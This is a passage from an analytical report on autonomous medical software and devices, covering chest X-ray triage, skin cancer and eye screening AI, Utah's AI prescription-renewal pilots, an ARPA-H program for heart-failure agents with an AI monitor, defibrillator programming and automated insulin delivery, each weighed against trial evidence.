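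The number of misses also depends on what counts as an abnormality. In Finland, the software and the original radiologist disagreed about 156 X-rays that the software had called normal. Two of the study's authors reviewed them and judged 147 of the findings unimportant, including healed rib fractures and any finding visible only from the side. The other nine were mild, such as a slightly enlarged heart. Those judgments may well be right, but an independent panel would have been more convincing, especially since one of the study's authors worked for Oxipit. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal", which may mean something different for a healthy young adult than for an old person with chronic lung disease.

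A miss rate can also look low because it includes X-rays that a radiologist would still read. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a competing product at five British hospital sites without letting its results affect care. They found 31 clinically significant misses among 63,083 X-rays, or 0.05%, but the software called only 12,422 of those X-rays normal. Among these, the ones that might go without a radiologist's reading, the miss rate was 0.25%, five times as high.

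### Discharging patients with suspicious skin lesions

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses people whose family doctor suspects skin cancer. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use, recommends DERM for conditional use while researchers gather more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). According to Stanciuc's *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (2026), 18 NHS trusts (local hospital organisations) in the South East were using DERM by October 2026, and it could discharge patients without a dermatologist.

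Staff photograph the lesion, including through a dermoscope (a magnifying instrument), and the software assigns it to a category such as melanoma, another skin cancer, a precancerous patch or benign. In an autonomous service, a benign result can end the case. The software is not allowed to assess children, people with four or more lesions, or lesions that are ulcerated, larger than 2.3 centimetres, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that the company's system sends patients with the darkest skin to a clinician if its DERM software would otherwise have discharged them.

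According to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. A program that discharged every patient would be right 94% of the time while missing every cancer, so the number of missed cancers matters far more than overall accuracy.

The best recent evidence comes from a trust in north-west England where a dermatologist still reviewed the photographs before the DERM software could discharge anyone. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions. Dermatologists reviewed 311 of DERM's diagnoses, discharged 231 of those patients and asked to see the other 80 in person. Four of the 80 had cancers that DERM had called benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more likely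 to spread.

So the reviewers asked for 20 appointments for each cancer they caught. That 5% yield is close to the 6% for urgent referrals in general. If the NHS considers those referrals worthwhile, the reviewers' caution hardly seems excessive.

The true number of misses may be higher, because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that both the software and the reviewer thought harmless. The study's main comparison, in which DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and the dermatologists' was 88.5%, also leaves out lesions that were not biopsied. A dermatologist had been worried enough to order each biopsy, even when cancer was not the first diagnosis on the form.

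DERM labelled the lesions of another three patients as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin, but all three had cancer, including one invasive melanoma. They still saw a dermatologist because this trust sends patients with that label to a clinic. A trust that used the same software but gave these patients low priority could have delayed their diagnosis.

Skin Analytics had earlier reported in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* that no patient discharged after a DERM assessment had come back with cancer in the same lesion. This is weaker evidence than a biopsy, because patients with slow-growing cancers may not return for years and some patients move away. NICE remains concerned about missed or delayed diagnoses. It notes that a second reading by a clinician could reduce this risk, but that DERM might then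 not free up any dermatologists' time.

### A trial that kept the radiologist

The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI, which supporters of autonomous diagnosis sometimes cite, had excellent results, but radiologists still read every mammogram. About 106,000 women took part. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the software's findings to help them.

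Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups and reports the trial's earlier finding that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

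That saving came almost entirely from dropping the second radiologist. If one radiologist reads every mammogram, the workload can't fall by more than half, and MASAI came close to that limit. The trial compared one radiologist plus software with two radiologists, so it can't show what would happen with no radiologist.

Other data suggest that the remaining radiologist matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The version used in MASAI had given 87.1% of them a score of 10. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, about one in eight of these cancers would have gone undetected. A newer version gave 93.5% a score of 10, which would reduce the share missed to about one in 15. A screening programme could choose a safer cut-off and let software clear only the very lowest scores,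 but that would need a separate test that allows for automation bias among MASAI's radiologists.

### New patients and new equipment

A good result for any of these systems in one place may not hold in another. The share of patients without a result, for example, was far higher at the German hospital than in the pivotal trial. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR flagged 141 of the 142 people who needed a referral, but also 191 of the 616 who didn't. That false-alarm rate of 31% is about three times the rate in the pivotal trial.

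Manufacturers can answer part of this objection by retesting their systems when the equipment changes. A new version of the eye test uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of this version at eight primary care sites. Skin Analytics (2026) has announced a version of DERM that assesses photographs from an ordinary smartphone. The results from north-west England came from dermoscopic images, so they are not evidence that the smartphone version is equally safe.

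Performance can also decline gradually as patients, scanners or standards change. Radiologists normally discover such problems by comparing their reports, but they can't do this for X-rays no radiologist has read. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared.

Rereading a sample of the X-rays that software has cleared is sensible, but a small sample won't reveal much. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays and makes 15 important misses, as in the British study of ChestLink, and a radiologist rereads 5% of them. The chance that the sample contains none of the misses is about 47%. If the software got worse and made 30 misses, the chance would still be about 22%. A hospital would need to reread a much larger sample or trace patients who later turned out to be ill.

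### Diseases nobody is looking for

An eye specialist who checks for diabetic damage may also notice signs of glaucoma, but IDx-DR is not designed to detect them. In the pivotal trial, it cleared six of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 of the 26 who had changes that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. It referred the others for suspected retinopathy, so they would have reached a specialist largely by chance.

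Abràmoff and colleagues reply that the benefit of early detection is well established for diabetic retinopathy but not for these other diseases. This is a fair defence of the software's design, but it does not help a patient who leaves believing their eyes are healthy. Clinics can reduce this danger by telling patients that the test covers one disease and does not replace a full eye exam.

A similar problem arises when the image really is normal but the patient is ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend one. A later Danish study, described in HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, found that an AI tool's mistakes were often more serious for the patient than those of radiologists. The lead researcher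 thought this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account, and concluded that software which issues reports alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care.

### An expert, or no examination at all

The last dispute is about what to compare the software with, since experts also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. In the Danish hospitals, radiologists' routine reports identified 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays, compared with ChestLink's 99.1%. But ChestLink achieved this by passing more than 90% of all X-rays to a human. Any reader can miss very little disease by clearing very few people, so this doesn't show that the software reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

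For diabetic eye disease, the alternative to automated diagnosis is often no examination. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, only 50–60% of Americans with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, had a yearly eye exam, and the share was 30–40% in some poorer areas. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, in which all the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes appointment completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral.

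An exam helps only if people with a positive result go on to see a specialist. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 64% of them did. Galindez, Wang and colleagues found that about 70% kept their appointment at a New Orleans hospital (*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). At Stanford, according to Digital Diagnostics, only 30.3% followed up at the university's eye institute, compared with 11.5% after remote readings by human specialists.

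Whether the software helps can depend on these rates. In the clinic with 200 cases of retinopathy among its 1,000 patients, if half of those with the disease would see an ophthalmologist without the software, and the ophthalmologist detects 73% of cases, 73 people would be diagnosed. The software flags 174 of the 200, of whom about 122 would reach a specialist at the New Orleans rate but only 53 at the Stanford rate. At the Stanford rate, the clinic would do better without the software, unless many of the missing patients went to another eye doctor. Quick results seem to help. In a Rwandan trial described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of patients who heard the AI-supported result immediately attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

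Without automated reading, chest X-rays are usually still reported, but late. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report. A patient whose cancer is visible on one of those X-rays could benefit if software removed the normal ones from the queue, even if it occasionally made a mistake.

DERM has to meet a higher standard because its patients already have an urgent referral and would otherwise get a dermatologist's opinion, though perhaps after a longer wait. A trust that removes the reviewer saves dermatologists' time but misses cancers like the four in north-west England. To justify this, it would have to show that dermatologists use the time to find at least as many cancers elsewhere or to treat cancers sooner, which nobody has yet measured.

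## Can an AI be allowed to prescribe, one step at a time?

The autonomous diagnostic systems in the last section leave treatment to a doctor. Utah is now testing whether software can also write prescriptions. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription. In the second, a physician still checks each one, but only after the patient may already have the drug. In the third, a physician checks only a sample. Moving in stages lets the state stop if something goes wrong, but each new stage removes some of the review that would reveal a problem.

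Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, in return for safeguards and regular reports. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three companies with agreements to renew existing prescriptions: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI. A fourth company, Nolla Health, is allowed to diagnose acne and start treatment.

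### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It signed its contract with Utah in October 2025 and launched the renewal service in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed despite its title, the system may extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose. A renewal has six steps:

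1. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug and a pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the patient's identity. If it can't match them, the request ends there.
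3. The system searches Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and anything else the patient takes.
5. The system compares the answers with treatment guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug.
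6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a notice that an AI generated it. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a human at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number of refills. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company sends the renewal to Surescripts but leaves patients to tell their own doctors.

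The contract lists 192 drugs, but the state has since removed two, the headache drug butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. Most of the drugs are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and allergies, but some can do serious harm. Apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Refusing to renew them can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke.

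### Three phases

The contract reduces physician review in phases. In Phase One, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. The AI becomes autonomous in Phase Two, when physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In Phase Three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase Two as a 10% sample. The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now moves to Phase Two separately, once the system has handled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves.

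This is an improvement, because under a single total Doctronic could have reached 250 mostly with allergy tablets and statins, then started renewing blood thinners on its own after only a handful of those renewals had been reviewed. One weakness of the new rule is that it counts prescriptions, whereas the original contract counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If patients also come back to renew the same drug, 250 prescriptions in a group may come from far fewer than 250 people.

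The original contract also lists the measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its description of the phases sets no passing score. The state's general policy requires a tool to reach a set rate of agreement before it advances. Without a published number, outsiders can't tell whether Doctronic has met the standard.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in Phase One. Its 12-month term ran to October, and the state says it will continue only if the office decides to extend it. All results published so far come from the period when a physician approved every prescription renewal.

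### What the first results measure

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

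Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report these percentages without the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. To give a sense of scale, here is what the percentages would mean for 250 requests:

| | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 180 |
| – first physician agreed | 164 |
| – only the second physician agreed | 11 |
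| – neither agreed | 5 |
| AI escalated | 70 |
| – physician found this appropriate | 48 |
| – physician found this overly cautious | 22 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also seen the other 91% and questioned one in twenty of those, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

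The disagreements don't show that the AI was wrong, either. In most of them, the second physician thought the first had asked for more than was necessary. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. The review model from earlier in the report would count many of these objections as spoiled outputs, but they do little harm. An unnecessary blood test usually means a delay for the patient, while a missed drug interaction can put them in hospital. This difference in harm makes Phase One review easier to justify than its rate of false objections suggests.

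The more basic problem is that the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys and the AI did not detect them, the physician would probably have approved the renewal too. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, which could have influenced them, as it did the dermatologists who gave up correct answers.

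The reviewers were Doctronic physicians, and the company will save money if their work becomes unnecessary. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the review, even if the reviewers were honest, and the state has started an independent evaluation. Doctronic's original proposal also relied on agreement with clinicians, citing a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly involves new, short-term problems, so the study provides little evidence about renewing a heart drug for the fifth time.

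Measuring safety requires finding out what happened to the patients. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had graded the risk in cases of disagreement as none, minor, or minor to moderate. These signs are encouraging, but the agreement requires the company to report only harms it becomes aware of. For example, a patient with internal bleeding would go to an emergency department, where the staff might never learn that an AI had renewed the drug.

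Even with perfect reporting, 250 cases without serious harm would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such harm at about 1.2%, by the formula given earlier. If no serious harm occurred in Phase One or Phase Two, which together cover 1,250 patients under the original contract, the bound would fall to about 0.24%. In Phase One, a physician approves each renewal, so a clean record would reflect the physician's decisions as well as the AI's. Assessing the AI alone would require counting all its dangerous recommendations, including any that the physician stopped.

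In Phase Three, as with the cleared X-rays, a small sample could easily contain none of the errors. If five of a month's 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all of them about 77% of the time, and a 10% sample about 59% of the time. Doctronic also plans to run automated checks on every conversation and to study escalated cases each quarter. These measures would help only if the AI detected something odd about the dangerous cases.

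Changes to the software could also make the early results less relevant. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. Overly cautious escalations have made up about 9% of all requests so far, so the benefit to patients could be substantial. But these were the hardest cases for the AI, and its record on easier ones would be weak evidence of how well it would handle them. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

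### The medical board objects

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment, because doses need adjusting, new drugs can interact with old ones, and a treatment may have stopped working. Patients who repeatedly renew without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

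The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI asks the same questions a doctor would, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. Its main argument was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care.

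That was a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether that physician is needed. Other critics focused on this point. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in a May letter that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight and stronger safeguards.

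The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks after the board's letter, notes that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they may stop taking their pills if an AI can't renew their prescriptions.

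The memo also concedes much of the board's case. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient obtained, while a full health record may show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital told her to stop taking the drug last month. The memo acknowledges that this missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. An emergency doctor also works without a full record but can examine the patient.

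The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or hold a free video visit first. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must suggest one or the other and ask patients who refuse why. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor and would show what stops patients from sharing their records. But the office thought the stricter rule would add little safety partly because physicians review every renewal in Phase One. That will no longer be true in Phase Two, so the office should at least reconsider the stricter rule before then.

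A second reason was that the drug list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes that patients on certain blood thinners see a physician regularly and have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. It also proposes a blood test for patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. These sensible precautions suggest that the original list was less cautious than the state had claimed.

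No one yet knows how much the program helps patients. In the spring, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases. Pavelle cites an estimate of 125,000 preventable American deaths a year from people not taking their medicines, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. An AI that renews prescriptions quickly could prevent some of those deaths, but only if it reaches people who would otherwise have gone without their medicines.

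### A first prescription for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, lets the AI decide more than Doctronic does, which renews drugs for patients who already have a diagnosis and a treatment from a clinician. Nolla's AI assesses the patient's skin, decides whether the problem is mild acne, and chooses a treatment from a short list of creams and other skin products. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

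Nolla also withdraws the physician sooner:

| | Doctronic, original contract | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew an existing drug | Whether the patient has acne, and which treatment to start |
| Approval before action | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Audit of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Audit of a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |

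The system that decides more gets less review, which makes sense if the state matches review to the severity of possible harm. An unsuitable acne cream will usually irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it, while the wrong decision about a blood thinner can kill. A hundred patients without serious harm would give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such harm. That would be alarming for a heart drug, but we already have strong reasons to expect a much lower rate for acne creams.

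Nolla's AI can also treat the wrong disease, a mistake Doctronic's can't make. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne but may need different treatment. Doctors also avoid some acne creams during pregnancy. The reviewers therefore need to check the diagnosis against the patient's photographs or history, and check that the prescription suits the diagnosis.

The state seems to have learned from the earlier pilot. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators for clinical and technical review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The medical board now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval. The group may have a heavy workload, since the state asked the board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 proposals.

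### An AI that watches the AI

The Utah pilots keep humans as the main reviewers but reduce how much they review. A federal program for heart failure plans to have a second AI do part of the reviewing. In September 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) chose the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million program. The teams will build AI agents that look after patients between visits, and a separate system to monitor the agents. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* lists medications, appointments, diet and exercise among the things an agent should be able to adjust autonomously.

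Heart failure is a much harder test than acne. Patients usually need four classes of drugs, which doctors start and increase over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other lab results. Most patients never reach the recommended doses. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist. An agent that adjusted the drugs could therefore do a lot of good, but a single wrong adjustment can cause kidney injury or a dangerous heart rhythm.

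UpDoc, Atman Health and Tempus AI are building agents for patients. In UpDoc's system, a language model holds the conversation and can propose a change in treatment, but it has no authority to make the change. A system of rules written by clinicians checks the proposal against approved protocols, and the change takes effect only if the proposal passes.

Suppose a patient reports swollen ankles and the model proposes a higher dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The rules might require a recent kidney test, blood pressure above a certain level and a limit on the dose increase. The dose can't rise if any of these conditions fails, however persuasive the patient or the model is. Clinicians can also read and test the rules, which they can't easily do with a language model. Atman uses its rules, more than 9,000 clinical criteria, to make treatment decisions as well as to check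 them.

Either design still depends on the information the model gathers from the patient. If a patient mentions a potassium supplement and the model fails to record it, a dose could pass every rule and still be dangerous. The rules can't cover every combination of illnesses, so the agent has to recognise when a patient falls outside them and call a clinician.

Stanford University is building the monitor, which works in three stages that use progressively more computing power. The first looks for outliers, such as a dose that is unusual for similar patients. The second applies rules that screen for known dangers. The third is an AI agent that investigates the case and gives a reason for each conclusion, so that a person can inspect them. The design is meant to save computing power by applying the simpler checks widely and reserving the agent for suspicious cases.

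The drawback is that later stages can't catch a dangerous recommendation that an earlier one missed. If each of three stages caught 90% of the dangerous recommendations that reached it, and an alarm required a flag at every stage, the whole system would catch about 73%. The first stage is likely to have the most trouble with an ordinary dose given to the wrong patient, because the dose itself looks normal.

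A monitoring AI has advantages over a doctor. It can check every recommendation instead of 5–10% of them, it doesn't get bored after 500 correct ones, and its developers can test it on thousands of planted errors. But it might make the same mistakes as the treating agent, particularly if both use similar language models or read the same incomplete record. It could also produce too many alarms. Suppose the agents make 10,000 recommendations a week, ten of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Clinicians would get about 109 alarms, only 8% of them real, and might start dismissing them, as they do with sepsis alerts.

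ARPA-H expects the monitor to detect unsafe recommendations in real time, but detection protects the patient only if something stops the recommendation before it takes effect. The developers will have to decide whether the monitor can block a dose by itself or must wait for a clinician. Blocking every suspicious dose could delay needed treatment, while waiting for a clinician could leave a dangerous change in place overnight.

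Nobody has yet shown that any of this works in the program's patients. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently, and the teams building the agents must apply for authorization from the Food and Drug Administration within 24 months. Atman plans to begin in "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. This can safely reveal obvious mistakes, but not how patients would fare under the agent's decisions. If the agent recommends a higher dose and the doctor keeps the old one, next week's blood test reflects the doctor's choice. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans to follow its own shadow-mode tests with randomized trials, which could measure whether patients do better when the agent's recommendations take effect.

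## Can a person take over from a machine that is already treating the patient?

A doctor can usually check a proposed prescription before the patient takes the drug, but some machines treat patients too quickly or too often for anyone to check each treatment first. With these machines, people can only set the rules in advance, watch, and step in if something goes wrong. Stepping in works if someone can tell what the machine is doing and has enough time to act, which is often true of an insulin pump and almost never true of an implanted defibrillator.

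### A shock within seconds

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device, usually under the skin of the chest, with a wire that runs into the heart. It protects people at risk of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. Someone in this state passes out within about ten seconds and will usually die unless they get a shock within the next few minutes.

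The ICD measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart beats faster than a programmed threshold for long enough, the device checks whether the rhythm looks dangerous, for instance by comparing the shape of each beat with a normal one. It may first try a burst of rapid pacing, which can end some fast rhythms painlessly. If that fails, or the rhythm is too fast for pacing, the device charges, confirms that the dangerous rhythm is continuing, and delivers a shock. The whole process often takes less than 20 seconds.

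The device can also mistake a harmless rhythm for a deadly one. Hard exercise or a disorder of the heart's upper chambers can push the heart rate over the threshold, and a broken wire can produce electrical noise that resembles fibrillation. A needless shock is painful and can itself trigger a dangerous rhythm. According to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, modern programming has reduced needless shocks to 7% over four years. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. Each year, the devices treated 3.5% of these patients appropriately and 2% needlessly.

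Doctors used to program ICDs to act fast, because they thought any delay could be fatal. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) tested this in MADIT-RIT, a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three kinds of programming and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Programming | When the ICD treats | Patients with needless therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
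| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

Most of the needless therapy was pacing, not shocks. Patients in the two new groups also got less of the therapy that doctors had considered appropriate, but had no more bad outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. The result for needless therapy is very strong, but the result for deaths is weaker because it rests on 34 deaths in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group, and the drop with delayed programming was not statistically significant. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) describes the findings as hypothesis-generating and raises the possibility that pacing, which doctors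 had considered fairly harmless, hurts some patients.

The doctors in this trial improved the treatment by changing the machine's rules before any emergency began, not by taking over from it. Doctors can also reprogram the ICDs that patients already have, without surgery. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that many patients have devices that doctors programmed before these trials.

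During an episode, hospital staff can suspend shocks from most ICDs by placing a magnet over the device, which helps if a broken wire is causing repeated shocks. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes that patients could confirm treatment through a phone app. The idea has merit because a person who is awake and feels well may not need a shock immediately. But someone in ventricular fibrillation can't answer a phone, so the device would have to deliver the shock if it got no response.

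### A new dose every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis over several hours, and too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump, and software adjusts the dose every 5 to 10 minutes. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

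Here is one simplified cycle with invented numbers:

1. At 12:00 the sensor reads 180 mg/dL. Five minutes earlier it read 175.
2. The software projects the rise of 1 mg/dL a minute forward by half an hour, to 210.
3. Earlier doses have left 1.2 units of insulin still active. In this patient each unit lowers glucose by about 50 mg/dL, so the forecast drops by 60, to 150.
4. The target is 110. The forecast is 40 too high, which calls for another 0.8 units.
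5. The pump gives only 0.2 units, because the forecast may be wrong. At 12:05 the cycle starts again.

If the reading were instead 95 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, with no insulin still active, the forecast would be 65 and the pump would stop delivering insulin. But the pump can't remove what it has already delivered, which keeps working for hours, so if earlier doses were too large, the patient has to eat sugar.

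Meals are the hardest part, because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it. Most systems are therefore *hybrid*: the user enters each meal into the pump and takes a dose for it. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, counted six clinically approved systems, all hybrid. With one of them, the iLet, the user has to announce a meal but not say how much carbohydrate it contains. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them.

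With *fully closed-loop* systems, users don't have to announce meals. One such system, CamAPS Liberty, received European approval for type 1 diabetes in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. Users can still have some control. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial of a related system in which teenagers could press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the software more or less aggressive, though the researchers told them not to do so routinely.

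*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomized trials with 786 participants. Automated delivery increased the time their blood sugar was in the normal range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Type 2 diabetes is an easier test than type 1, because many patients with type 2 still make some insulin.

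The evidence for leaving out meal announcements is weaker. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study of 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes at a residential camp, whose glucose was in range 80–83% of the time whether or not they announced their meals. The study tested each method for only three days and was too small to detect modest differences. MedTech Dive reports that 24 people with type 2 diabetes spent 24% more time in range on a fully closed-loop system from Insulet than on injections.

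Recalls show how the same products fail. A software defect in Tandem pumps could trigger an automatic correction dose when the user didn't expect one, with a risk of low blood sugar, according to a notice reproduced in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. Some of Insulet's Omnipod pumps were recalled because they could leak insulin, and the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall: Insulet Removes Omnipod Pods* lists 24 serious injuries and no deaths as of May 20, 2026. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall: Insulet Removes Certain Omnipod 5 Pods*, which covers a different problem, lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths.

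The leak is an example of a fault that a person may detect more easily than the machine. If the software counts leaked insulin as delivered, its glucose forecast will be too low, and any extra dose may leak as well. The user might feel wet skin or smell insulin. According to a news report carried by Webull, the leak may not trigger an alarm, even in automated mode, so users shouldn't rely on alerts alone.

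### Sedation with an expert nearby

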